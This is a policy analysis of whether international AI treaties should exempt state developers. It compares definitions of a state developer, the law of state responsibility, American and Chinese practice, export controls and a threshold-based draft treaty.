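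The proponents of jurisdictional certification began with civilian AI mainly because private companies were ahead. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also thought civilian regulation was feasible, since organisations such as ICAO offered a model, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. They called the regulation of military AI urgent and said governments should pursue it in parallel. They expected civilian rules to influence military AI because armed forces rely on civilian suppliers. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) lists "laying the groundwork for governing military AI" among the plan's advantages.

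The argument from private leadership holds as long as private companies lead. Exempting state developers does little harm when they train small models, but it gives governments a reason to train large ones or to arrange for companies' training runs to count as state runs.

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, covers civil aircraft but exempts "state aircraft", meaning those used in military, customs and police services. Classification depends on use, so a state-owned airline's passenger jets are civil. This works because a regulator can reclassify an aircraft whenever its use changes. A training run happens only once, so reclassifying a model afterwards would be too late to regulate its training. Under the convention, governments must also have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate state aircraft, a modest duty that an AI treaty could copy.

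### What the authors have argued since

Four of the twelve authors, including Trager and Harack, also worked on the 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, which covers civilian, military and intelligence AI. The report says that proposals for governing military AI remain underexplored, and it deliberately assumes that future treaties may have to regulate even very sensitive uses in detail.

The report proposes ways to make such rules compatible with secrecy. Rival governments could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre in which software checks confidential records and reveals only whether the rules were followed. Monitoring devices in the network cables could reveal false records. The report also suggests studying data centres in movable containers, which armed forces could inspect and then take to undisclosed locations. For now, it advises governments not to put AI facilities beside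 advanced military hardware, so that inspectors could later visit the facilities without seeing the hardware.

This weakens the 2023 argument that military AI should wait because arms control is too difficult, but doesn't refute it. Much of the equipment is untested and, according to the report, nothing will happen without political will. The original authors also haven't all moved in the same direction. Sarah Kreps, another of the twelve, contributed with colleagues to a 2025 collection that regards traditional arms control as poorly suited to very advanced AI and favours separating military applications from civilian ones.

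In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that governance below the level of the state, including self-restraint by developers, is insufficient when the rewards of harmful actions outweigh the disapproval they attract. A military laboratory in an arms race may face such rewards.

Harack and colleagues also ask how worried a country should be if it can perfectly monitor 80% of a rival's AI hardware and none of the rest. They say the answer depends on the agreement's aims. If the aim is to limit large training runs, 20% unmonitored could be far too much. Suppose a country has two million chips like those in the running example, and exempt state developers hold a fifth of them. Those 400,000 chips could finish the example's run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

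### Five definitions of a state developer

A treaty could define a state developer by who owns, controls, or funds it, whom it has a contract with, or where it trains its models. Four real cases, none of them at the frontier, show how much the choice of definition matters.

The US Energy Department has seventeen national laboratories, and contractors run sixteen of them. At Argonne, one of the sixteen, the government owns the site, but a company belonging to the University of Chicago employs the staff. Argonne has worked on AuroraGPT, a family of language models for science.

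Apertus is a Swiss language model that anyone can download. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula.

The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's research council. The institute trained Falcon 180B (2023), a model with 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It used chips rented in Amazon's cloud.

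Tilde, a private Latvian company, won computing time in a European competition and trained its TildeOpen model on LUMI, a publicly owned supercomputer in Finland. Training the 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Test | Argonne | Apertus | Falcon 180B | TildeOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership: the state owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control: the state directs the training | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | No |
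| Funding: the state pays most of the cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Contract: the developer trains to the state's order | Yes | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Place: the training uses public computers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Exempting developers that the state owns would give odd results, although ownership looks like the easiest test. It would exempt the developer of a Swiss model built for the public, but not Los Alamos, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, because a contractor runs that laboratory. Drafters could instead look at who owns the buildings, but the exemption would then depend on where a model is developed rather than on who owns the developer.

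A test based on funding errs in the other direction, since it would probably exempt all four. The result would also depend on how much state money is enough to qualify. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, so a rule that counted any state funding could classify both as state developers of a foreign country.

State control is closest to what the exemption is meant to protect, but outsiders can't easily observe it. The UAE's national security adviser chairs the Emirati company G42, whose shareholders include a state investment fund and Microsoft. A register may show who chairs and owns G42 without showing who decides which models it trains.

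An exemption based on a contract is easier to document, but it covers private companies whose models mostly serve civilians. One based on where the model was trained is the easiest to verify, but it covers Tilde and not the Abu Dhabi government's own institute.

The effect of these choices depends on the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP. Apertus and Falcon 180B exceed this, so an ownership test would exempt two models that the treaty would otherwise cover. Trager and colleagues' definition would probably still cover both, because neither was built for military or intelligence work. But that definition depends on a model's purpose, which is what inspectors have the most trouble checking.

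Drafters could exempt only developers that pass the ownership, control and place tests together. None of the four cases clearly would. The exemption would cover only developers like a signals intelligence agency that trains a model with its own staff in its own building. Outsiders could check compliance fairly easily, but the exemption would disappoint any government that relies on contractors for its most secret work.

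### Borrowing from the law of state responsibility

International law already has rules for deciding when someone's conduct counts as a state's own. The UN's International Law Commission set them out in 2001 in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. Courts use them to decide whether a state is responsible for a wrong, and drafters of an exemption could use them to decide whether a training run counts as a state's own.

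Article 4 attributes to a state everything its organs do, including its regional organs. A defence ministry would be an organ, and the Abu Dhabi institute might be. Article 5 adds the conduct of bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are exercising it. Under Article 8, a private company's conduct is also attributed to the state if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

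These rules handle the four cases better than any single test does. Los Alamos could qualify under Article 8 even though a contractor runs it, while Tilde would almost certainly not qualify. Apertus is harder to classify. The Swiss universities are public bodies and could count as organs, but if they don't, Article 5 is unlikely to cover them because training a public language model is hardly an exercise of governmental authority.

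Funding a group does not by itself make a state legally responsible for the group's conduct. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels but did not have the "effective control" needed to be held responsible for their abuses. The International Law Commission's commentary likewise says that state ownership of a company doesn't automatically make the company's conduct the state's.

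These rules developed in disputes where governments usually wanted to deny a connection, because admitting one made them liable. An exemption would instead give them a reason to claim one. A ministry could say that it had instructed a company to carry out a training run, and the proof would be in the ministry's own classified files.

A treaty could restore some of the balance by requiring a government that claims the exemption for a training run to accept responsibility for any harm the model causes abroad. A government might then hesitate to claim a company's commercial model as its own, but the requirement would do little to deter it from claiming a model it meant to keep secret.

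Drafters should probably leave out Article 11, which covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran's approval of the students occupying the American embassy had turned the occupation into an act of the state. A similar clause for AI would let a government exempt a training run after a company had finished it.

### Turning a private run into a state run

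A government that wants to exempt a company's training run can buy the company, commission the run, requisition the computers or take over the project. Which of these works depends on how the exemption defines a state developer, and some would cost the government very little.

Suppose a treaty prohibits runs above 10^26 FLOP but exempts any developer in which the state has a majority stake. The company in the running example could set up a subsidiary, sell 51% of it to the defence ministry for a nominal price, and lend it the $1.1 billion that the run costs. The subsidiary would train the model and license it to the company, which would sell it to the public. The register would correctly list the subsidiary as a state developer.

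The other tests have similar weaknesses. A ministry could satisfy a contract test by ordering one version of the model, a place test by leasing the data centre for four months, or a control test by appointing an official to approve the training plan. The funding test costs more to exploit, because the ministry would have to pay more than half of the $1.1 billion, though it could get some of this back through lower prices later.

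A project may come under state control for reasons other than evading the treaty. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a scenario in which a laboratory funded by the defence ministry absorbs university scientists' programmes, and the scientists move away from open research. Under a funding test, their training runs would become exempt although the models had not changed. A government might also seize a project because it thought the model was dangerous, and the exemption would then remove the treaty's duties when they seemed most necessary.

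*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* starts from the opposite expectation to Trager and colleagues, considering a future in which governments play a major role in developing AI and the actors trying to evade the rules are well-resourced states. Exempting state developers would then leave out the projects that an agreement most needed to cover. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by binding each country's own development.

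The risk of conversion is greatest where companies and the state are already hard to tell apart, as under China's policy of military-civil fusion. But the American government also has several ways to turn a private run into a government one.

### American powers and public projects

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before any others. The company is paid and keeps its property, so such an order could turn a commercial training run into a state run under a contract test but not under an ownership test. During the dispute over Claude in February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the act to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs.

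The government can also take property outright if it pays fair compensation. During the Second World War, the army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha for more than three years and then gave it back. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owners could be compensated for the lost value of their business as well as for the building and machines. A government could likewise take over a data centre for four months, train a model there and then return the data centre to its owner.

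The president can't do this by order alone, however. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. One law, the Military Selective Service Act, does authorise seizure when a company refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The act covers orders for "articles or materials", and whether this includes a trained model is untested.

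Buying shares is simpler. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. This is far from a majority, but a treaty with a low ownership threshold would have to account for such stakes.

Public projects also make the place test harder to apply. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to train scientific AI models on federal data. The department had already announced a machine for Argonne called Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Solstice could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under eight months at the chip speed in the running example, and its actual chips are faster.

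The department also plans to share computers with companies. An official told Reuters that companies would provide the equipment and investment for two computers at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, the department would host them, and both would share the computing power. If a company trained its own model there, a test based on where training takes place would exempt that training run.

It might be even more important for the treaty to cover a larger state project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It recommends that the US government also create a programme at an Energy Department laboratory to develop ways of verifying treaties on powerful AI between the United States and China, which might both come to want a slower pace.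 An exemption for state developers would leave a centralised project free of any agreed limit, even if its own government wanted one.

### When an exempt model reaches civilians

State laboratories often pass their work on to companies. In the United States, the Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980 made transferring technology a legal duty of federal laboratories. If a ministry trains a general-purpose model, selling or publishing it later may therefore be normal practice.

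Rules that bind only developers could miss a model that a government trains and a company then sells. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A company that received a finished model from the government and sold it unchanged would not have trained it. If the government were also exempt, nobody would have the developer's duties for that model.

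A treaty could end the exemption when a model leaves state control. Whoever released the model would then have to test it, secure it and report on it as though no exemption had applied. These checks would come too late to affect training, as they do for military systems that enter civilian use under the EU's AI Act. Drafters could ask state developers to keep the same records as companies from the start, without showing them to anyone until release. This would be a small burden on a ministry and would reveal nothing about models it never released.

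The ministry could use distillation to get around a release clause, keeping the original model and letting a company train a smaller one on its outputs. New York's RAISE Act once covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A company could therefore sell some of an exempt model's abilities without becoming a frontier developer.

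### Government developers in American laws and bills

California has no general exemption for state developers. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of "catastrophic risk", which limits the risks the law covers, not which developers it covers. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

It is less clear whether a government body is a "person" who can be a frontier developer. American courts usually presume that the word does not include the government. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, but that the private operators of charter schools were. By analogy, a state agency might fall outside SB 53 while a contractor doing the same work would not.

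Federal laboratories have further protection under the US constitution. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that states cannot directly regulate a federal facility doing federal work, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly permits them to. Federal laboratories in California, such as Lawrence Livermore, are therefore probably exempt from SB 53, although the law has no explicit exemption for them.

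SB 53's $500 million revenue test also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. An affiliate is any "person" that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Whether a foreign state developer meets the test can therefore depend on whether its government counts as a person. If the Abu Dhabi government does, its AI institute is an affiliate of its national oil company and easily exceeds the threshold; otherwise, the institute's own revenue may be too low.

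New York comes closer to an owner-based exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the Act exempts universities doing academic research and, by name, the Empire AI Consortium and Institute. Empire AI is a partnership of universities that runs a computing centre with state money. Naming it avoids all five definitions, and the legislature can add other names. California's law has no exemption for universities, although it set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, as the California Assembly analysis notes.

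Like SB 53, the RAISE Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, so it is unclear whether government bodies count as developers. Nobody has tested this in court. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Three federal proposals would give the national government more power than either state law does. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes all three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Congress has passed none of them.

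The main duties in these bills fit companies better than government laboratories. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but a military laboratory might never release its model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. People can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has waived its immunity, so this liability might not extend to a federal laboratory. A regulator in the Commerce Department would have trouble blocking a Pentagon model without the president's support.

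Congress could settle whether AI rules cover state developers with an explicit clause, as it did for federal facilities and air pollution. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that federal facilities did not need state pollution permits, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make these facilities comply to the same extent as private ones. The president may exempt a particular federal source for up to a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it, and must report each exemption to Congress. A similar clause for AI would cover state developers by default, and the president would have to exempt military training runs individually and report each exemption to Congress.

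## Military-civil fusion in China and the lesson of US export controls

An exemption for state developers works between countries only if each country accepts the other's account of which developers belong to the state. China would be the hardest case because of military-civil fusion, its policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. American export officials have faced a similar problem for years, since they have to decide which Chinese customers are civilian.

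### Where the policy came from

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms companies to make civilian goods too, both to help the economy and to make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made it central to defence policy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces this history. Deng wanted the defence industry to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi also wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on civilian companies and universities.

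Most of the policy's measures are incentives. The government has changed procurement rules so that more civilian companies can compete for defence work, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies. The Decoder also mentions tax incentives for companies that adapt civilian products for the armed forces. Beijing's Zhongguancun district has an industrial park for military-civil fusion, where the company Magicode makes combat simulations for the PLA.

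Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016, is close to what the planners of military-civil fusion intended. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. Tengden then sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company that is not state-owned supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

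In policy documents, Chinese officials ask private companies to take part in military-civil fusion. One Communist Party communiqué calls for guiding "superior private enterprises" into military research, production and maintenance, which implies that many good companies were still outside the defence sector.

American officials often go further and infer that a Chinese company will give the PLA its technology if asked, whatever its ordinary business. They point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In a joint report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which they describe as "developed under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

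The intelligence law sets out what the Chinese state can demand, but it is little evidence of how often the state makes demands or what private companies supply.

### What the PLA buys, and from whom

McFaul and colleagues looked for evidence in the PLA's purchases. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The notices named 1,560 winners. The researchers then used company websites and business registers to sort the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

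| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total stated value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The 410 is an estimate from the average contract and the share of notices that give a price.)

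People who think fusion is working can cite the 243 nontraditional vendors that make up 72% of the repeat winners, while sceptics can cite the 63% of stated contract value that went to state-owned enterprises. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. One of them, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

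McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused any of this. China's civilian technology industry grew enormously over the same period and might have won military customers anyway. Private companies still face high barriers, especially in bidding to supply major weapons.

The categories are also less firm than they appear in the table. iFlytek Digital counts as a nontraditional vendor because it does not report state ownership, but it used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. iFlytek sold its stake in 2021, reportedly to a group that included its own executives. An inspector who relied on the company's own account of its ownership would not learn this history.

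The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates Chinese universities by their defence ties, and its ratings can be used to test how well specialists sort institutions in advance. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the institute had rated 14 as medium or low risk and had left out another eight. East China Normal University, which it rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate. An exporter who avoided only the universities rated high or very high risk would have missed 22 of the 51.

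The study is weaker evidence about general-purpose models. It counts drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as AI-related work, and it leaves out classified contracts. The notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, less than half the $1.1 billion cost of the training run in the running example. If the PLA has paid to pre-train a frontier model, the payment isn't in these records.

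### Models the PLA can download

The PLA may not need to pay for training, because Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement notices that the two House committees collected. In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run and adapt GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it asked for four families of Chinese models that would run offline, so that staff could use them to write software and build AI agents.

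A notice of 10 July 2026 went further, specifying DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network on which the model would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In another notice that month, the PLA sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. The notices show what the PLA wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

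An army that downloads a model needs no contract with its developer. American companies use the same models in this way. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States for customer support, and that it has never paid a Chinese model developer. A PLA unit could also run Qwen on its own computers without Alibaba knowing. Under a treaty, checking for contracts between developers and armies would not reveal this use.

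The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Visits do not reliably show whether an army directs a company's model training. OpenAI's contract provides for its engineers to work inside American military commands, which does not by itself mean that the military directs OpenAI's training.

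Chinese military researchers have also used Western models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could download. They had tuned an early version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta replied that its licence prohibited military use and that the PLA's use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw copies already on other people's computers. A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

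Even keeping a model's weights private may not stop the Chinese military from benefiting from it. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* describes Chinese developers distilling closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The US government has responded mainly by restricting the companies. In October 2026 it barred federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products. China's foreign ministry said it opposes the "overstretching" of national security, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026). The House chairmen want the restrictions to cover other Chinese models in federal contract work too.

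Diplomacy also affects which companies Washington puts on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House kept DeepSeek off the list to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi. DeepSeek's absence from the list therefore isn't evidence that American officials considered the company civilian.

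### How export controls tried to sort customers

American export controls have separated military from civilian customers since long before anyone regulated AI training. They have used military end-use rules, which depend on what the buyer will do with a product, such as install it in a missile, and military end-user rules, which depend on who the buyer is. Under an end-user rule, a sale to an army needs a licence even if the army wants the product for a hospital.

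The second test also applies to companies. Suppose a Chinese manufacturer makes lorries for both the army and the public, and orders an American component for the public model. The component's end use is civilian, but the manufacturer may still be a military end user, because under American rules the term includes organisations whose work supports military end uses.

The United States applied only the end-use test to China until April 2020, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added the end-user test. The law firm Covington warned in *BIS Tightens Export Controls* (2020) that many Chinese organisations might meet the new test, depending on how officials interpreted "support". Exporters would need a licence to sell any listed product to an organisation that met it, whatever the product was for.

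The bureau also removed an exception for civilian buyers that day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) explains that the exception had let companies export certain sensitive goods to countries such as China and Russia without prior review, if the buyer was a civil end user and the purpose was civilian. Exporters therefore judged for themselves whether a sale met both conditions.

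The bureau acted because exporters could no longer apply them reliably. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, civilian and military technology in these countries had become so integrated that companies found it harder to tell whether a sale would serve the military. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces the Elimination of License Exception CIV* (2020) adds that the new rules targeted countries with a "military-civil fusion" doctrine, where the risk of diversion was higher.

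The bureau still sorted customers, but it had moved the job from exporters to its own officials, who could refuse a licence or ask for more information. In December 2020 it also began to name military end users, including 58 in China, and warned exporters that unlisted organisations could still qualify.

For advanced AI chips, the US government changed its approach more radically in October 2022. The new rule required a licence to sell China any chip above certain limits on computing performance and connection speed, whether the buyer was an internet company or the air force. Officials no longer had to find out who the real user was, but they did have to set the limits correctly. Nvidia soon sold China a version of its chip with connections slow enough to fall just outside the limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the limits a year later.

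In January 2026 the government relaxed the chip rule, and the bureau began to consider licences for Nvidia's powerful H200 chip case by case. Allowing some sales meant that officials had to judge the buyers again. The chairman of the House China Select Committee wrote to ask for measures that would "effectively and reliably prevent prohibited end users" from gaining access. He also said that DeepSeek was already running on restricted Nvidia chips, which would mean that the controls on the chips themselves had been evaded.

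This history is a rough natural experiment. It shows that the American government lost confidence in letting exporters separate civilian from military customers in China, but that is weaker evidence that sorting failed than a count of how often civilian buyers passed goods to the PLA would be. Because rivalry with China was also growing, officials might have tightened the rules even if sorting had worked fairly well.

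A chip fits in a suitcase and can be transferred after it crosses a border, whereas a large training run stays in one or a few data centres for months. Export officials get little Chinese cooperation, while a treaty could give inspectors access to records and buildings. But a finished model is much easier to pass on than a shipment of chips.

### The Pentagon's list in court

The US government's broadest attempt to name China's military-linked companies is the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law. The law covers companies that the PLA owns or controls and any "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. A company can count as a contributor without being state-owned, for example by receiving government help through a military-civil fusion zone.

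On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to its 1260H list and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The additions included Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent had been on the list since 2025, so the Pentagon now counts three of China's most prominent AI companies as aiding the Chinese military, as Fortune noted. None of the three is state-owned. In February the Pentagon had posted an earlier version that named Alibaba and Baidu, but it withdrew that version within minutes without explanation.

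A listed company can't win Pentagon contracts, and from 2027 the Pentagon can't buy its products through other suppliers either, though it faces no formal sanctions. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes a further rule that cut off Pentagon contractors that share lobbyists with listed companies. Alibaba sued in June, arguing that its services are built for retail, logistics and business software.

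Several companies have since won rulings against the Pentagon.

| Company | Date in 2026 | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| WuXi AppTec (biotechnology) | 7 August | The Pentagon may not give the listing any effect while the lawsuit continues |
| DJI (drones) | 14 August | A lower court must reconsider a finding that rested only on secret documents |
| Hesai (laser sensors for vehicles) | 18 August | The Pentagon must show Hesai its unclassified evidence, hear a reply and decide again |
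| Alibaba | 26 October | The government may not deny contracts to companies because they share Alibaba's lobbyists |

Xiao (2026) details the August rulings in *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* and counts 188 companies on the list. The appeals court ruled unanimously that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process by giving it no notice and no meaningful chance to respond. But the judges left the listing in place for national security and foreign policy reasons, according to Guancha's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026). Alibaba also remains on the list while its main case continues.

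The Hesai and DJI rulings concern the Pentagon's procedure and evidence, and neither establishes that the company has no military ties. But they suggest that a government may have trouble explaining its classifications in public, even to its own courts. Under a treaty, it would have to explain them to the other side, which would be less willing than an American judge to accept secret evidence.

### What this means for exempting state developers

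A treaty that exempted state developers would reverse the consequences of being on such a list. American officials now have reason to define "military-linked" broadly, because companies given that label face restrictions. If the label instead exempted a company's training runs from the treaty, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would escape its limits because they are on the Pentagon's list. The Chinese government might then want to describe Alibaba as part of its defence industry, while the United States argued that it was a shopping and cloud company.

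American negotiators would therefore need a much narrower definition in the treaty than in their export rules. For instance, a rule that combined the ownership, control and place tests would exempt a PLA laboratory but not Alibaba. As long as the PLA gets its general-purpose models by downloading them, the rule would still cover most of the relevant training. But China's leaders could tell the PLA to train its own models, and the United States would already have agreed not to inspect that training.

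China could make the same complaint about American companies. The four companies that signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025, including OpenAI, could each receive up to $200 million, more than a thousand times the average award to a nontraditional vendor in China. One such contract, if paid in full, would be worth about twice the total of the stated awards to the 243 vendors. The comparison isn't exact, because the American figures are maximums and the Chinese ones leave out secret work. Still, if military contracts are the test, a Chinese official has more reason to worry about OpenAI than an American has, based on McFaul and colleagues' data, to worry about most of the PLA's private suppliers.

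An American negotiator would probably answer that the companies can refuse and go to court, as Anthropic did. A Chinese negotiator could point to how the Pentagon treated Anthropic afterwards. The freedom to sue is a real difference, and no Chinese AI company is publicly known to have taken the PLA to court. But that freedom may not reassure a rival that mainly cares whether the American military gets the models.

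The PLA has long been interested in the American approach, and in 2021 CSET found that it regarded the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for AI development. China also restricts exports by user and by use. In December 2024 it banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. It has also sanctioned ten American companies over the Pentagon's list, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026).

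Each government suspects the other's private companies, so both might accept a narrow exemption that keeps those companies subject to the rules. For that to happen, each would have to care more about limiting its rival's best laboratories than about keeping its own free to work secretly for the armed forces.

Partial separation of military and civilian AI is enough for some purposes. In its notices, the PLA asks for models that run on isolated military networks, so the computers serving soldiers are already separate from those serving civilians, even when the model is the same. An agreement about training could exempt those networks if they were too small to train a frontier model.

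Lists can also be useful when mistakes do little harm. The 40 state-owned enterprises in McFaul and colleagues' data account for 63% of the stated contract value, so restricting only them might delay the PLA considerably, even if hundreds of smaller companies remained unrestricted. A limit on frontier training leaves room for far fewer mistakes, because a single exempt laboratory could train the model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

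Treaty negotiators would have fewer organisations to classify than export officials do, because only a small number of companies in either country can afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP. A treaty could name each of them. Alibaba would still be hard to classify, since both Airbnb and the PLA want to run the models it publishes.

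## Covering all training above a threshold, whoever owns it

A rule that covered every training run above a set amount of computation would not require anyone to classify Alibaba as civilian or military. The same limit would apply to a shopping company, a defence ministry and an army laboratory. Several groups have drafted treaties of this kind. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published the most detailed one in November 2025. Their limits are severe because they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. A treaty with much higher limits could still treat military training in the same way.

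### What Article IV requires

Under Article IV, each country promises not to conduct training runs above the limits and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. A country would therefore be in breach whether its defence ministry or a contractor in its jurisdiction trained a model above the limits, so nobody has to decide whether the contractor counts as part of the state. The promise about a country's own conduct also has no territorial limit, so it should cover an army data centre on a foreign base.

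The developer's purpose doesn't matter either. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an army that exceeded them to train a logistics model could not excuse itself by explaining what the model was for.

| Size of a new training run | What the draft agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A report in advance, approval and monitoring |
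| Above 10^24 FLOP | No training, unless the agreement's technical body authorises an exception |

Further training of existing models has a lower limit.

The paper sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP on the expectation that models of that size won't be dangerous with current methods, and to leave some margin for better methods. It cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, as a precedent for a numerical cap.

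Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a country must give the technical body its training code, access to its training data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. They check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

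Covering all training above the threshold would place an unusual demand on militaries. The Pentagon would need a Chinese inspector's approval to start even a run of 10^23 FLOP, which costs roughly $225,000 in chip time.

The technical body can also authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception may allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that smaller runs will get approval. The list also includes other activities that the technical body's director considers safe, so Article IV doesn't rule out an exception for a military project. But the United States and China can each veto any exception, so neither could exempt its own army without the other's consent.

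### Why the line is at 16 chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. Article V therefore requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The number 16 comes from how long such a cluster would take to reach the training limits. Each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second when it uses low-precision numbers. The authors assume that half of this speed goes into useful work:

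16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

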